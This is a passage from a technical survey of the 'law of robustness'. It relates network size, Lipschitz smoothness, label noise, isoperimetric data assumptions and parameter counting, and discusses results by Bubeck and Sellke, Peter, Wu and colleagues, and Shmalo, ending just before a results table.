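Robust overfitting has also persisted through several changes in training method. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce it by smoothing the model during training, partly through distillation. A teacher model's graded outputs may lie closer to the average label than a single hard label does, which would lower the noise level. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* describes early stopping and weight averaging as only partial remedies.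 The optimiser Muon speeds up the early phase of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 it reached 40–44% accuracy against several kinds of attack at once within 10 to 15 passes, compared with 25–35% for standard gradient descent. Robust overfitting still appeared later in several runs, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) recommends early stopping based on robust validation accuracy.

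### How closely a robust model can fit noisy labels

A theoretical result ties the damage more directly to noise. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, consider labels that equal a smooth function f* plus random noise ξᵢ with standard deviation σ. They require a method to match every training label to within δ. An attacker may then move each new input by up to r, and the error is the largest squared difference between the prediction and f* that the attacker can cause. They prove that the best achievable error, up to constants, is the error without the matching requirement plus the average over x of

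E max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊²,

where the maximum runs over the training points within distance r of x, and (·)₊ replaces negative values with zero. The attacker can move the input onto the worst of these training points, where the model has copied the noise.

If δ is at least a large enough multiple of √(log n), nearly all the noise lies within the tolerance, and the requirement does no significant harm. If δ stays below a fixed multiple of σ, the extra error grows like nrᵈ while nrᵈ is small. Once r reaches order n^(−1/d), roughly the distance between neighbouring training points, the error no longer shrinks as the dataset grows. At somewhat larger radii, the error increases with more data.

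Peng and Yang also ran simulations with a single input variable. In one, 80 training points lay between −2 and 2, f* was x³ − x, and the noise had variance 0.5. The table gives median errors over 100 repetitions.

| Method | Largest gap to a training label | Error without attack | Error at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial fit | no requirement | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, pulled towards the labels | 0.91 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
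| The same, pulled closer | 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local fit with a singular kernel | 0 | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights | 0 | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first four methods are almost equally accurate without an attack. Under attack, the error rises with the closeness of the fit.

Peng and Yang's bound does not depend on the number of parameters, so a larger network cannot avoid it. Under the law of robustness, a model with nd parameters can interpolate smoothly. The two results are compatible because they concern different data. Random points in hundreds of dimensions lie far apart, so an attacker who can change an input only slightly cannot reach a training point. Ignoring constants, the critical radius n^(−1/d) for 60,000 points is 0.33 in 10 dimensions and 0.99 in 784, for inputs between 0 and 1. In low dimensions, neighbouring points with different noise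 make every close fit steep, and the only remedy is to fit less closely.

### Cross-entropy and models with several outputs

For cross-entropy and the other Bregman losses, to which Das and colleagues extended the law, the noise level takes a different form. Each of these losses starts from a strictly convex function φ and measures how far φ(y) lies above the tangent to φ at the prediction a:

D(y, a) = φ(y) − φ(a) − ∇φ(a)·(y − a).

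This is squared error when φ(u) = ‖u‖², and cross-entropy when φ(u) = Σ uⱼ log uⱼ and the label names a single class. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that class.

Let ȳ be the average label at some input. Averaging D(y, a) over the labels at that input gives

E D(y, a) = E D(y, ȳ) + D(ȳ, a).

The second term is never negative and is zero only when a = ȳ, so the average label is the best prediction. The first term, averaged over inputs, is the noise level. For cross-entropy, the noise level is the entropy of the label given the input. With two classes and natural logarithms, it is 0.33 if 10% of the labels are wrong and 0.145 if 3.3% are. A classifier whose training loss is well below the noise level has fitted part of the noise.

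The theorem for cross-entropy has stricter conditions than the one for squared error. Every class must have at least a fixed probability α > 0 at every input. Errors spread evenly over all classes meet this condition, but a dataset where most images are clear and a few are ambiguous does not. The required number of examples also grows like K³ for K classes. With ten classes, a failure probability of 1%, and a 3.3% error rate spread evenly over the wrong classes, the theorem requires at least 400,000/ε² examples, leaving out its unspecified constant, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The lower bound is also weaker by a factor of K, so it falls to order 1 at K² times fewer parameters.

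Peter's result for squared error avoids most of this loss. The number of samples required no longer depends on K and is about 60,000/ε² for a failure probability of 1%. The bound on the Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures the steepness of a model with outputs f₁, …, f_K. The ordinary Lipschitz constant compares the length of the change in the output vector with the length of the change in the input. The Frobenius constant, Lip_F, is the square root of Σ Lip(fⱼ)². If each output copies a different input coordinate, the ordinary constant is 1 and Lip_F is √K. If all outputs rise together along one direction, the two constants are equal.

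Peter proves that Lip_F satisfies the law with no loss in K. The bound for the ordinary constant loses a factor of √K only because one constant is converted into the other. This loss disappears when the noise is independent of the input, but whether it is necessary otherwise is an open question. Ordinary class labels fall into the open case because their noise is the difference between a vector with a single 1 and the vector of class probabilities, which can be independent of the input only if those probabilities are the same for every input.

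### Do language models fit below the noise level?

A language model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. Its labels are noisy because many continuations are usually possible. Von Berg and colleagues write that current language models operate deep in the interpolation regime, with enough capacity to bring the training loss close to zero, but they give no measurement. Das and colleagues suspect that this may not be true of current language models, which train on web-scale text.

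The number of tokens per parameter limits how far a language model can fit below the noise level. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Let g be the predictor that gives every continuation its true probability, and let f be any other model, chosen before the text is drawn. Averaged over the texts that could arise, the ratio of the probability f gives the text to the probability g gives it is at most 1. The chance that f gives the actual text at least 2ᵇ times as much probability as g is therefore at most 2⁻ᵇ. A model stored in B bits is one of 2ᴮ possible models, so by a union bound, it is very unlikely that any of them beats g by much more than B bits in total.

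If Chinchilla stores each parameter in 16 bits, its training loss can be at most about 0.8 bits per token below the noise level. That is less than the 1 bit of uncertainty in a choice between two equally likely words, so the loss could be near zero only on text whose next token is almost always predictable.

Measurements of memorisation suggest that the true limit is much lower, because training does not use all 16 bits. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained hundreds of transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. When the training data were random, a model could learn only the data themselves, so the researchers could count every bit it stored. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model that used all of this capacity to memorise could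 fit the data at most 0.18 bits per token below the noise level.

Other estimates are lower. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers trained on random labels, which would reduce the limit to 0.04 bits per token. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts.

Real text uses up less of this capacity for memorisation. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until their capacity is full, and that memorisation of particular examples then declines as the models begin to generalise. A model can still reproduce some passages word for word, but the law concerns the average over the whole training set. A model that has memorised a small share of its text may fit the rest worse than the best predictor would. There is therefore little reason to think that the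 premise holds for large-scale pretraining at 20 tokens per parameter, and no reason to expect interpolation.

In fine-tuning, by contrast, developers continue training on a much smaller dataset. A model with 70 billion parameters has 14,000 parameters for every token in a set of 5 million, which is ample to memorise them all. Even a small adapter, a set of extra parameters that developers train while the original model stays fixed, can store a lot. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2 bits per adapter parameter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and notes that the true capacity may be higher. Whether a fine-tuned model fits below the noise level therefore depends mainly on how long training continues.

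The theorem for cross-entropy does not yet cover either case, because it requires a sample larger than K³, where K is the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, K³ is about 10¹⁴, roughly 90 times the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training set.

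## What the law assumes about the data

The factor d in the law of robustness comes from assuming that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function of a random input stays close to its average, and closer in higher dimensions. Many textbook distributions satisfy this assumption. Whether photographs do is an open question, and the factor d disappears for some distributions that violate isoperimetry.

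### The definition

Under c-isoperimetry, as defined with the theorem, a bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)). With L = 1, c = 1 and d = 784, a typical deviation is 0.036, and a deviation of 0.2 or more has a probability below one in a million. The same c has to work for every such function, including the length of x, the brightness of a single pixel, and the distance from x to the nearest image in a fixed collection, all of which have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

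The dimension appears in the proof of the law only in the ratio d/c, so a distribution with d = 784 and c = 78.4 gives the same guarantee as one with d = 10 and c = 1. Peter points out that the theorem uses no other property of the space, so it holds for any set of inputs with a notion of distance, where d is just a number that describes concentration. The effective dimension for the law is therefore d/c, whatever the number of pixels.

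### Gaussians, spheres, cubes and curved surfaces

For Gaussian inputs with variance 1/d per coordinate, c is 1. A linear function w·x with ‖w‖ = L is normally distributed with standard deviation L/√d, so the bound is nearly exact for it. The bound also holds for every other function with the same Lipschitz constant.

The isoperimetry constant c depends on the scale of the inputs. If each coordinate has variance 1 instead of 1/d, a single coordinate is a function with L = 1 and variance 1. Isoperimetry limits the variance of any function with L = 1 to 4c/d, so c must be at least d/4 and the effective dimension d/c is at most 4. This doesn't weaken the law, because the inputs are also √d times longer, so a function can fit the same labels with a Lipschitz constant √d times smaller.

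Uniform distributions on the unit sphere and on a solid cube of diameter 1 also satisfy isoperimetry, with a c that does not grow with d. For the uniform distribution on only the corners of the cube, c must grow with d. Suppose each of 784 pixels is black (0) or white (1/√d) with equal probability, and let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest image with at most half its pixels white. This function has L = 1, but it is zero for about half of all images and at least 0.13 for about one in six, a much wider spread than 0.036. The spread shrinks only like d^(−1/4) as d grows, so the effective dimension of such images is at most of order √d.

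Bubeck and Sellke list further cases, including a Gaussian plus an independent vector of small length. The case most relevant to images is a curved surface of k dimensions inside the d-dimensional input space. The law holds with k in place of d if the surface's Ricci curvature, which measures how strongly it curves on average over directions, is positive and of order k everywhere. For example, k is 10 for points spread evenly over a ten-dimensional unit sphere inside a 784-dimensional pixel space.

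Isoperimetry also holds after a smooth transformation of the inputs. Peter notes that passing them through a map with Lipschitz constant M multiplies c by at most M². If a generator with Lipschitz constant M turns a k-dimensional Gaussian vector of length about 1 into images, the images have an effective dimension of at least k/M². This bound is useful only if M is moderate, and M is large for a generator that maps nearby vectors to clearly different kinds of image.

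### Separate clusters

Data that fall into separate clusters violate isoperimetry in every dimension. If cat photographs and dog photographs form two equally common clusters a distance 1 apart, a function with Lipschitz constant 2 can equal +1 on all cats and −1 on all dogs. Its average is 0, and it differs from that average by 1 at every input.

This is why the theorem also allows mixtures, at the price of a larger sample. In Peter's version, r clusters require

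nε² ≥ 2¹² r log(16r/δ).

For random labels that the model interpolates (ε = 1) and a failure probability δ of 1%, the law requires about 30,000 examples if the data form one cluster, 66,000 for two clusters and 400,000 for ten. MNIST's 60,000 images are therefore too few if each of the ten digit classes forms its own cluster. Better constants would lower these numbers, but the law still needs some condition linking the number of examples to the number of clusters, because any distribution is a mixture of single points and would otherwise qualify.

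The law can fail when the data has too many clusters. Suppose the n training inputs are drawn from n³ random points on the unit sphere, in enough dimensions that all the points lie at least distance 1 apart. The inputs are almost certainly distinct. Placing a bump of radius 1/2 around each of the n³ points turns any assignment of +1 and −1 to them into a function with Lipschitz constant 2. If 4ⁿ such assignments are chosen at random before the data is drawn, each one matches n random training labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so almost certainly at least one matches them all.

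The logarithm of the size of this class is about 1.4n, which corresponds to a model with order n parameters. The class contains a smooth fit however large d is, whereas for isoperimetric inputs the law implies that a fit would need a Lipschitz constant of order √d. So without some assumption about concentration, order n parameters can be enough for a smooth fit.

### A bound for all bounded data

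Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, asked what remains of the law when the inputs can have any distribution inside a ball of radius 1. They proved that a model with p parameters that fits ε below the noise level has

Lip(f) ≥ (ε/32) · √( n / (p log(36WJ/ε) + log(2/δ)) ),

where W and J limit the parameters as in the original theorem. Up to constants and logarithms, this is ε√(n/p). It holds for any way of measuring distance, including the largest change to a single pixel.

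The proof replaces isoperimetry with the fact that two points in the ball are at most 2 apart, so a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by at most 2L. This gives a tail bound of 2 exp(−t²/(8L²)), which has the same form as isoperimetry with d/c = 1/4. The rest of the argument is the same as Bubeck and Sellke's, but the resulting bound lacks the factor d.

The resulting bound constrains smoothness very little. By Peter's result on fitting, a class can fit ε below the noise level only if p is at least of order nε², up to logarithms. Substituting nε² for p gives ε√(n/p) = 1, so the bound is at most of order 1 whenever a fit exists, and it falls as the model grows. Exact interpolation of random signs already requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 1, because opposite labels differ by 2 and the points that carry them are at most 2 apart.

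Wu and colleagues conclude that on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. The isolated points show that this is enough for some distributions, but isoperimetric inputs require more, and for them the original law is the stronger result.

Wu and colleagues also present their bound as a proof of the two-layer conjecture for networks with weights of moderate size. But the conjecture, by Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, is a lower bound of order √(n/m), where m is the number of neurons. A two-layer network with m neurons has about md parameters, so the bound of Wu and colleagues is of order √(n/(md)), which is weaker by a factor of √d. For n = 60,000, d = 784 and m = 1,000, the conjecture gives 7.7 and their bound gives 0.28, ignoring constants.

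### A bound for models of any size

Under Wu and colleagues' other theorem, for inputs in the unit ball, every function that fits the data to an error ε below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least order εn^(1/d), regardless of how many parameters it has.

Functions with Lipschitz constant at most L form a limited class. To describe such a function f to accuracy η, we can cover the unit ball with at most (12L/η)^d balls of radius η/(2L) and record the approximate value of f at the centre of one of them. The value changes so little between overlapping balls that one bit, up or down, is enough to update it. The whole class therefore behaves like a model with about (12L/η)^d binary parameters.

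Fitting noise in n labels takes order n parameters when ε is fixed. Ignoring constants inside the power, (L/ε)^d must therefore be at least of order n, so L must be at least of order εn^(1/d). Wu and colleagues make this rigorous with Rademacher complexity, which is of order L/n^(1/d) for this class. The rest of their argument follows the derivation of the law from a generalisation bound.

Since n^(1/d) = exp((log n)/d), the bound stays of order 1 as long as log n is at most a fixed multiple of d. If n grows faster than every exponential in d, the bound grows without limit, and no model of any size can fit the noise smoothly. This happens because the training points crowd together, as in Peng and Yang's result.

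For 784-dimensional inputs, the threshold is around 10³⁴⁰ examples, so it has no practical importance there, but it matters in low dimensions. The table compares the n^(1/d) bound with the law of robustness for 60,000 isoperimetric inputs and ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of parameters at which √(nd/p) falls to n^(1/d). Adding more parameters than that doesn't lower the best known bound.

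| Dimension d | n^(1/d) | Parameters at which the two bounds agree |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.0 | 3,700 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 66,000 |
| 40 | 1.3 | 1.4 million |
| 784 | 1.01 | 46 million |

In ten dimensions, the bounds already agree at about one parameter per example. The usual interpretation of the law, that nd parameters allow a smooth fit, therefore applies only when the dimension is well above log n, which is 11 here.

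With its explicit constants, the theorem gives much weaker bounds than the table. For d = 10, n = 60,000 and ε = 1, it guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least 0.003, and raising this bound to 1 would take about 3 × 10²⁹ examples. The rate cannot be improved in general, because Wu and colleagues place n points at least n^(−1/d) apart and interpolate between them with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2n^(1/d). Random samples are less evenly spaced, so fitting every label exactly can require a larger Lipschitz constant.

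The theorem that Wu and colleagues call a "curse of big data" concerns only models that fit below the noise level. It therefore doesn't support their suggestion that, when a dataset is very large for its dimension, it may help to use fewer examples or to spread the inputs out by adding extra coordinates. Deleting examples makes it easier to memorise noise smoothly, but that is rarely the goal. A model that learns the average label can stay as smooth as that average however many examples there are, and more data make the average easier to learn.

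In the other direction, they prove that if a training method always returns a function with Lipschitz constant at most L, and the number of examples n is below ½(4L)^d, then some distribution makes the method's expected squared error exceed the noise level by at least 1/4. This distribution spreads its inputs over many separated points with unrelated labels, and the sample misses most of those points. We can infer little from this worst case about data in which nearby inputs usually have similar labels.

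### Heavier tails and log-concave data

Some distributions concentrate, but less sharply than a Gaussian, so they fall between isoperimetry and no assumption at all. Peter gives an example in which each coordinate independently follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1/√d. A single coordinate then exceeds t in absolute value with probability exp(−√d·t). This probability is about 1 in 22,000 when t is ten times the scale, whereas a Gaussian coordinate with the same variance would exceed that t far less than once in a billion draws. No value of c makes this distribution satisfy isoperimetry, because for every c, exp(−u) exceeds 2 exp(−u²/(2c)) once u = √d·t is large enough.

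Typical deviations are still of order 1/√d, as with a Gaussian, and only the rare large ones are too frequent. Peter calls the weaker property exponential concentration:

P(|f(x) − E f| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−√d·t / (√c·L)).

Bubeck and Sellke had already remarked that their argument gives a weaker law for distributions of this type, with a lower bound of order n√d/p. This falls short of √(nd/p) by a factor of √(n/p), which is a large loss for overparameterised models. Peter recovers the full bound, with the same constant as in the basic theorem, provided that

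n ≥ Q/61, with Q as in Peter's basic theorem, or about p log(48WJ/ε).

This is a minimum sample size for a given model, or equally a maximum model size for a given sample.

The condition comes from the union bound. Ruling out a smooth fit among about e^Q functions this way requires each function to fit the noise with probability below e^(−Q). For isoperimetric inputs, the probability is always small enough. With exponential tails, the estimate for very smooth functions is only exp(n − 8√(nQ)), which is small enough only when Q is below about 62n.

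With 60,000 examples, random labels and the smallest permitted W and J, the condition limits p to about 950,000, or 16 parameters per example. In 784 dimensions, the theorem covers only models with far fewer than nd = 47 million parameters. It shows that, up to constants, these models cannot be smooth, but it does not show whether nd parameters are necessary.

Some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because Peter constructs a class with Q above 2²⁸n in which the bound fails. Each function depends on its own Laplace coordinate, and there are so many coordinates that one of them almost certainly takes large values with the right sign at all n training points. That coordinate's function fits below the noise level with a smaller Lipschitz constant than the law would allow. The construction needs a dimension exponentially large in n, and Peter leaves open whether the bound can fail this way in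 moderate dimensions.

The main application is to log-concave distributions, whose density has a concave logarithm. They include Gaussians, Laplace distributions and uniform distributions on any convex body. If the variance is at most κ/d in every direction, Peter combines the theorem with a bound that Bo'az Klartag proved in 2023 to get exponential concentration with c of order κ log d. This weakens the law by a factor of √(log d), about 2.6 at d = 784. The factor would disappear if the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture, which Peter treats as open, is true. It does not appear for products of one-dimensional log-concave distributions or for uniform distributions on balls.

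### Unequal clusters and dependent samples

The original theorem for mixtures uses one constant c for all clusters, so a single loosely spread cluster weakens the bound for the whole dataset. Peter replaces the largest constant with the average, weighted by how common each cluster is. If 99% of inputs come from a cluster with c = 1 and 1% from a cluster with c = 100, the average is 1.99, and using it instead of 100 makes the lower bound about seven times larger.

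The average is enough because the proof sums deviations over all training points, few of which come from the loose cluster. The sample must have roughly the expected composition, which in this example requires only 47 points for a failure probability of 1%. The condition on the number of clusters still applies and is far stricter. Peter also assumes that the label depends only on the input, not on the cluster it came from.

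Training examples are often not independent. Consecutive frames of a video resemble each other, and so do successive states of a robot. Peter models such inputs as a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each input depends only on the one before. The chain's dependence on its past fades in roughly 1/γ steps, where γ, the pseudo-spectral gap, is a number between 0 and 1. Even if successive inputs are strongly correlated, the law keeps the rate √(nd/p), where n still counts every example.

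The rate still holds because the label noise remains independent given the inputs, and the proof relies mainly on that independence. A labelling tool that copies one annotator's mistake to the next hundred frames would violate this assumption.

The sample-size conditions severely restrict Peter's theorem for dependent data. One of them requires Q ≤ nε√γ/2,709, while a fit below the noise level is realistic only if Q exceeds nε²/1,024. As Peter notes, both can hold only if γ is greater than 7ε². Since γ is at most 1, ε must be below 0.38, so the theorem does not cover the interpolation of random signs. It also follows that p must be smaller than n/30,000, so the theorem does not cover overparameterised models, the case for which the law is best known.

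### The effective dimension of real images

Images have many pixels but do not fill the space of possible pixel values, so Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds for them with a smaller effective dimension. They cite two estimates that put this dimension slightly above 10 for MNIST, and one of the two puts it at about 40 for ImageNet, a collection of millions of photographs. Using 10 instead of MNIST's 784 pixels shrinks the lower bound by a factor of almost nine.

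A common way to estimate the dimension of a dataset is to count neighbours. In k dimensions, the number of points within distance s of a given point grows like s^k. If an image has 10 neighbours within some distance and 26 within a distance 10% larger, k is log 2.6 / log 1.1, or about 10. Averaging over many images gives an estimate for the whole dataset.

Neighbour counts measure the data's dimension at short distances, whereas isoperimetry concerns how much functions vary over a whole cluster, so the dimension from neighbour counts can be higher or lower than the effective dimension in the law. Bubeck and Sellke note that scale matters. On a sphere of radius r, functions with L = 1 vary r times as much as on the unit sphere, so the effective dimension is d/r² instead of d. If images have length about 1 and each digit forms a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 0.5, the effective dimension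 is 40. Counting neighbours would still give 10, because rescaling the data changes all distances by the same factor.

The effective dimension can also be lower than the neighbour count. Isoperimetry limits the variance of any function with L = 1 to 4c/d, so the effective dimension d/c is at most 4 divided by the largest variance of such a function. If the images in a cluster have a variance of 0.1 along one direction, their effective dimension is at most 40, however many pixels they have. Photographs vary far more along some directions, such as overall brightness, than along others, so this limit may be well below the pixel count.

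Bubeck and Sellke are unsure how accurate the estimates are for their purpose. In a rough calculation of model sizes for ImageNet, they assume that the effective dimension is about a hundred times smaller than the roughly 200,000 pixel values per image. That makes it about 2,000 rather than 40.

Measurements of this kind can rule out a proposed effective dimension d/c, since one Lipschitz function that varies too much is enough, but they cannot confirm it. That would require checking every Lipschitz function, including far out in the tails, where even a large dataset has no examples.

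Von Berg and colleagues tested the role of concentration by training networks of different widths on synthetic Gaussian inputs and measuring class stability, the average distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary. When they increased the variance of the inputs, which weakens concentration, stability scaled less well with width. This fits the theory, but Gaussian data satisfy isoperimetry by construction, so the experiment cannot show whether images do. They leave that question open, and also ask whether the law fails in practice when the effective dimension is small. That could happen on MNIST if its effective dimension is near 10, because the n^(1/d) bound implies that even a very large model could not fit noisy labels with a Lipschitz constant much below 3, up to constants.

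## What a parameter count measures

The law compares the number of parameters p with nd, but p enters the proof only through the covering net, the finite set of functions that stands in for the whole class. In the journal version, Bubeck and Sellke show that the logarithm of the net's size is at most

p · log(1 + 60WJ/ε),

where, as before, W limits the spread of the parameters and J the effect of changing them. What matters is therefore how many different functions the model can represent, and p is only one factor in that number.

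### Bits per parameter

The net specifies each parameter only to a limited precision, so a parameter has about 60WJ/ε distinguishable values and takes about log₂(60WJ/ε) bits to write down.

For example, W = 10, J = 100 and ε = 0.1 give 600,000 values, or about 19 bits per parameter. Making the weights a thousand times larger adds only ten bits per parameter and lowers the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant by about a fifth.

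Computers store each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so a network with p 16-bit parameters is one of at most 2^(16p) functions. The law for finite classes therefore applies directly, with log N = 11.1p and no condition on the size of the weights. The resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant is lower than √(nd/p) by a factor of √11.1 ≈ 3.3. Using 4 bits per parameter instead doubles the bound, because the class then has far fewer functions, but rounding a particular network's weights does not necessarily double its Lipschitz constant.

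The count includes functions that training would never produce. Regularisation, which favours simple solutions, may reduce a model's effective complexity, but Bubeck and Sellke see no easy way to use this in the proof, because the proof's net must approximate each function at every possible input. Weight sharing is easier to handle. A convolutional network applies the same filter at many positions in an image, and each shared weight counts once in the theorem. A filter with 27 weights and a bias therefore has 28 parameters, whether the network applies it at one position or at 1,024.

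### Encoding a long list in one number

Without any limit on W or J, a single parameter can represent as many functions as we like. Take a list of functions f₁, …, f_N with values between −1 and 1, and let a be a real number between 1 and N. If a is a whole number, the model outputs f_a(x). If a lies between k and k + 1, the model blends the two neighbouring functions:

f_a(x) = (k + 1 − a) · f_k(x) + (a − k) · f_{k+1}(x).

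A class that uses one parameter to pick a function from a list has p = 1. Bubeck and Sellke point out that such a list can contain a close approximation of every function with a given Lipschitz constant on a bounded set of inputs. On generic data, one of these functions fits the labels with a Lipschitz constant of order 1. If the law depended only on the number of parameters, it would require a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly √(nd), or about 6,900 for a dataset the size of MNIST.

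The theorem still holds because W is about N and J is at most 2, so log(1 + 60WJ/ε) is roughly log N. Rescaling a to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't help, because J then grows to about 2N. Fitting every possible labelling of 60,000 images takes at least 2^60,000 functions, so a would need about 60,000 bits, or 18,000 decimal digits.

### A three-layer network that breaks the law

Like a list of functions, some neural networks can encode this much in one weight. Bubeck and Sellke show this by constructing a three-layer network with a single trainable parameter.

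The construction divides the unit sphere into 2^d cells according to the signs of the coordinates, and removes a thin strip around each boundary, where some coordinate has absolute value below 1/(100 d^1.5). The strips cover at most a tenth of the sphere. Two remaining points in different cells differ by at least 1/(50 d^1.5) in some coordinate, so any assignment of +1 and −1 to the cells extends to a function on the whole sphere with a Lipschitz constant of at most 100 d^1.5.

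If n is at most 2^d/100, then with high probability at least three quarters of the training points lie alone in their cells. Some assignment matches the labels of all these points. If it ignores the labels of the other points, they add at most about 0.5 to the training error, so the total error is well below the noise level of 1.

The last step is to put all 2^(2^d) assignments into one network. By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, a two-layer network can represent any continuous function exactly if we can choose its activation function (the non-linear function each neuron applies), so each assignment can have its own network. Bubeck and Sellke combine the activation functions these networks need into one function σ by placing them on separate stretches of the number line. Fixed shifts select the right stretch for each network. In the last layer, the ℓ-th network has weight σ(a − ℓ), which is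 1 when a = ℓ and 0 when a is any other whole number in the range, so changing a switches from one network to another.

The Lipschitz constant of the resulting function depends on d but not on n. For d = 40 and n = 11 billion, it is at most about 25,000, whereas √(nd/p) with p = 1 is about 660,000. The function therefore violates the trade-off between size and smoothness, even though it is far from smooth.

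The contradiction disappears when we count bits instead of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke note that a random list of order n · 2^n assignments is enough, so the parameter a needs only slightly more than n bits, about one per label. Replacing p with n in √(nd/p) gives a lower bound of √d, and the constructed function's Lipschitz constant, of order d^1.5, is above it.

The example is artificial because the activation σ has no explicit description and the network has an enormous number of weights, nearly all fixed in advance. Bubeck and Sellke suggest looking for a similar construction with ReLU networks.

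### The conjecture for two-layer networks

The conjecture that started this line of work allows weights of any size. In its exact form, it concerns n generic data points (random inputs with random signs as labels) and a two-layer network with m neurons,

f(x) = Σ a_ℓ ψ(w_ℓ·x + b_ℓ),

where ψ is any Lipschitz activation and the numbers a_ℓ, b_ℓ and vectors w_ℓ are arbitrary. Bubeck and colleagues conjectured that, with high probability, every such network that fits all n labels has a Lipschitz constant on the sphere of at least c√(n/m), for some universal constant c > 0. They did not specify the probability, and wrote that even a proof that the statement holds with positive probability would be extremely interesting. They also expected the same bound for approximate fits.

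When p is of order md, √(nd/p) is of order √(n/m), so the universal law already implies the conjecture, up to logarithms, if the weights are at most polynomially large in n and d. The conjecture is harder to prove for larger weights.

Bubeck and colleagues proved three weaker versions of the conjecture. The first replaces the Lipschitz constant with an upper bound on it. That bound uses the spectral norm of the weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. It doesn't account for which neurons are active at which inputs, so it can be much larger than the true constant. The second has √(d/m) in place of √(n/m). It holds for every activation function, even one chosen after seeing the data, but it matches the conjecture only when n is close to d. With n = 60,000, d = 784 and m = 100, it gives 2.8 instead of 24. The third has the full √(n/m), but covers only polynomial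 activations of degree q, with n of order d^q.

In the preprint *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, Husain and Balle (2021) derived a lower bound of order √(n/m)/(AB) for two-layer networks whose output weights have total length at most A and whose neurons each have a weight vector of length at most B. They withdrew the preprint in March 2021, noting that its main result does not resolve the conjecture.

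The bound is too weak for that. By the standard estimate of Rademacher complexity, networks of this kind can match random labels only if AB is at least of order √(n/m). Dividing √(n/m) by such an AB leaves at most a constant, so whenever a fit exists, the bound gives no more than the distance between differently labelled points already implies. Husain and Balle's bound for deeper networks has the same weakness. They concluded from it that a smooth fit needs about log n layers, but with the weight limits they assumed, any fit, smooth or not, would need that many.

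### Why large weights do not help two-layer ReLU networks

Shmalo proved the conjecture in July 2026, up to one logarithmic factor, for ReLU and every other continuous piecewise linear activation. A covering net over the parameters is impossible when the weights are unbounded, so the proof uses a net over the functions instead.

Large weights in a ReLU network can have one of two effects. Consider two neurons with the same direction u, a vector of length 1:

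10⁶ · max(u·x − t, 0) − 10⁶ · max(u·x − s, 0).

Each neuron has a kink, where its slope changes abruptly, along a flat surface (a hyperplane) perpendicular to u. If s = t, the neurons cancel and we can delete both. If s is slightly larger than t, the output has a slope of 10⁶ between the two kinks, even if they are a millionth apart. So the large weights are either redundant or make the function steep.

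Shmalo turns this observation into a general statement by first rewriting the network in a standard form. Every ReLU network with m neurons equals

v·x + c + Σ αⱼ max(uⱼ·x − tⱼ, 0)

on the set of relevant inputs, with at most m terms, where each uⱼ has length 1 and all the kinks lie on different hyperplanes. Neurons that share a hyperplane merge into one, and neurons whose kinks lie outside the relevant inputs become part of v·x + c or disappear.

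Now choose a point on the j-th hyperplane that lies on none of the others. Such a point exists because two different hyperplanes share at most a thin slice. Near that point, only the j-th neuron has a kink, and everything else is linear. Moving through the point in the direction uⱼ changes the slope of the function by exactly αⱼ. A function with Lipschitz constant L has slopes between −L and L, so

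|αⱼ| ≤ 2L.

No other neuron can cancel this jump, however large its weights are. On the sphere, the same argument, applied to paths along the surface, gives |αⱼ| √(1 − tⱼ²) ≤ 2L.

The remaining parameters then have limits too. For Gaussian inputs, ‖v‖ is at most L(1 + 2m), since the slope at a typical point is at most L and the neurons contribute at most 2Lm to it. The constant c has a similar limit, because a function that fits the data must be close to a label somewhere. Smooth networks therefore all have a standard form with moderate coefficients, even if their original weights were enormous, and a covering net for them has a logarithm of order

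m d · log(m d (2 + L)/ε).

The rest of the proof follows Bubeck and Sellke. For a ReLU network that fits ε below the noise level, the result is

Lip(f) ≥ c ε √( n / ((m + 1) log(C(m + 1)nd/ε)) ),

where c and C are universal constants. It holds with probability at least 1 − δ if n is at least of order log(8/δ)/ε², and the labels may have any noise level. An activation with K straight pieces counts as K − 1 ReLU neurons.

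The argument fails on a circle, where d = 2. A kink there consists of two points rather than a curve or surface, so several neurons can share kink points without sharing a hyperplane. Shmalo gives an example with four neurons whose slope changes cancel, although the coefficients can be as large as we like relative to the Lipschitz constant. This is why the theorem for the sphere assumes d ≥ 3.

A second version replaces m with the number of different hyperplanes on which the function has kinks, provided there are at most n, so adding redundant neurons does not weaken the bound. For convolutional layers, however, this count can be much larger than the number of parameters. A layer with 64 filters at 1,024 positions can have 65,536 kink hyperplanes, even if its filters have only 1,792 parameters.

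Shmalo also trained ReLU networks on 192 points in 24 dimensions with random labels, using a penalty that favours small Lipschitz constants. All the networks fitted the labels to an error below 0.16. The table compares their steepest measured slopes with √(n/m).

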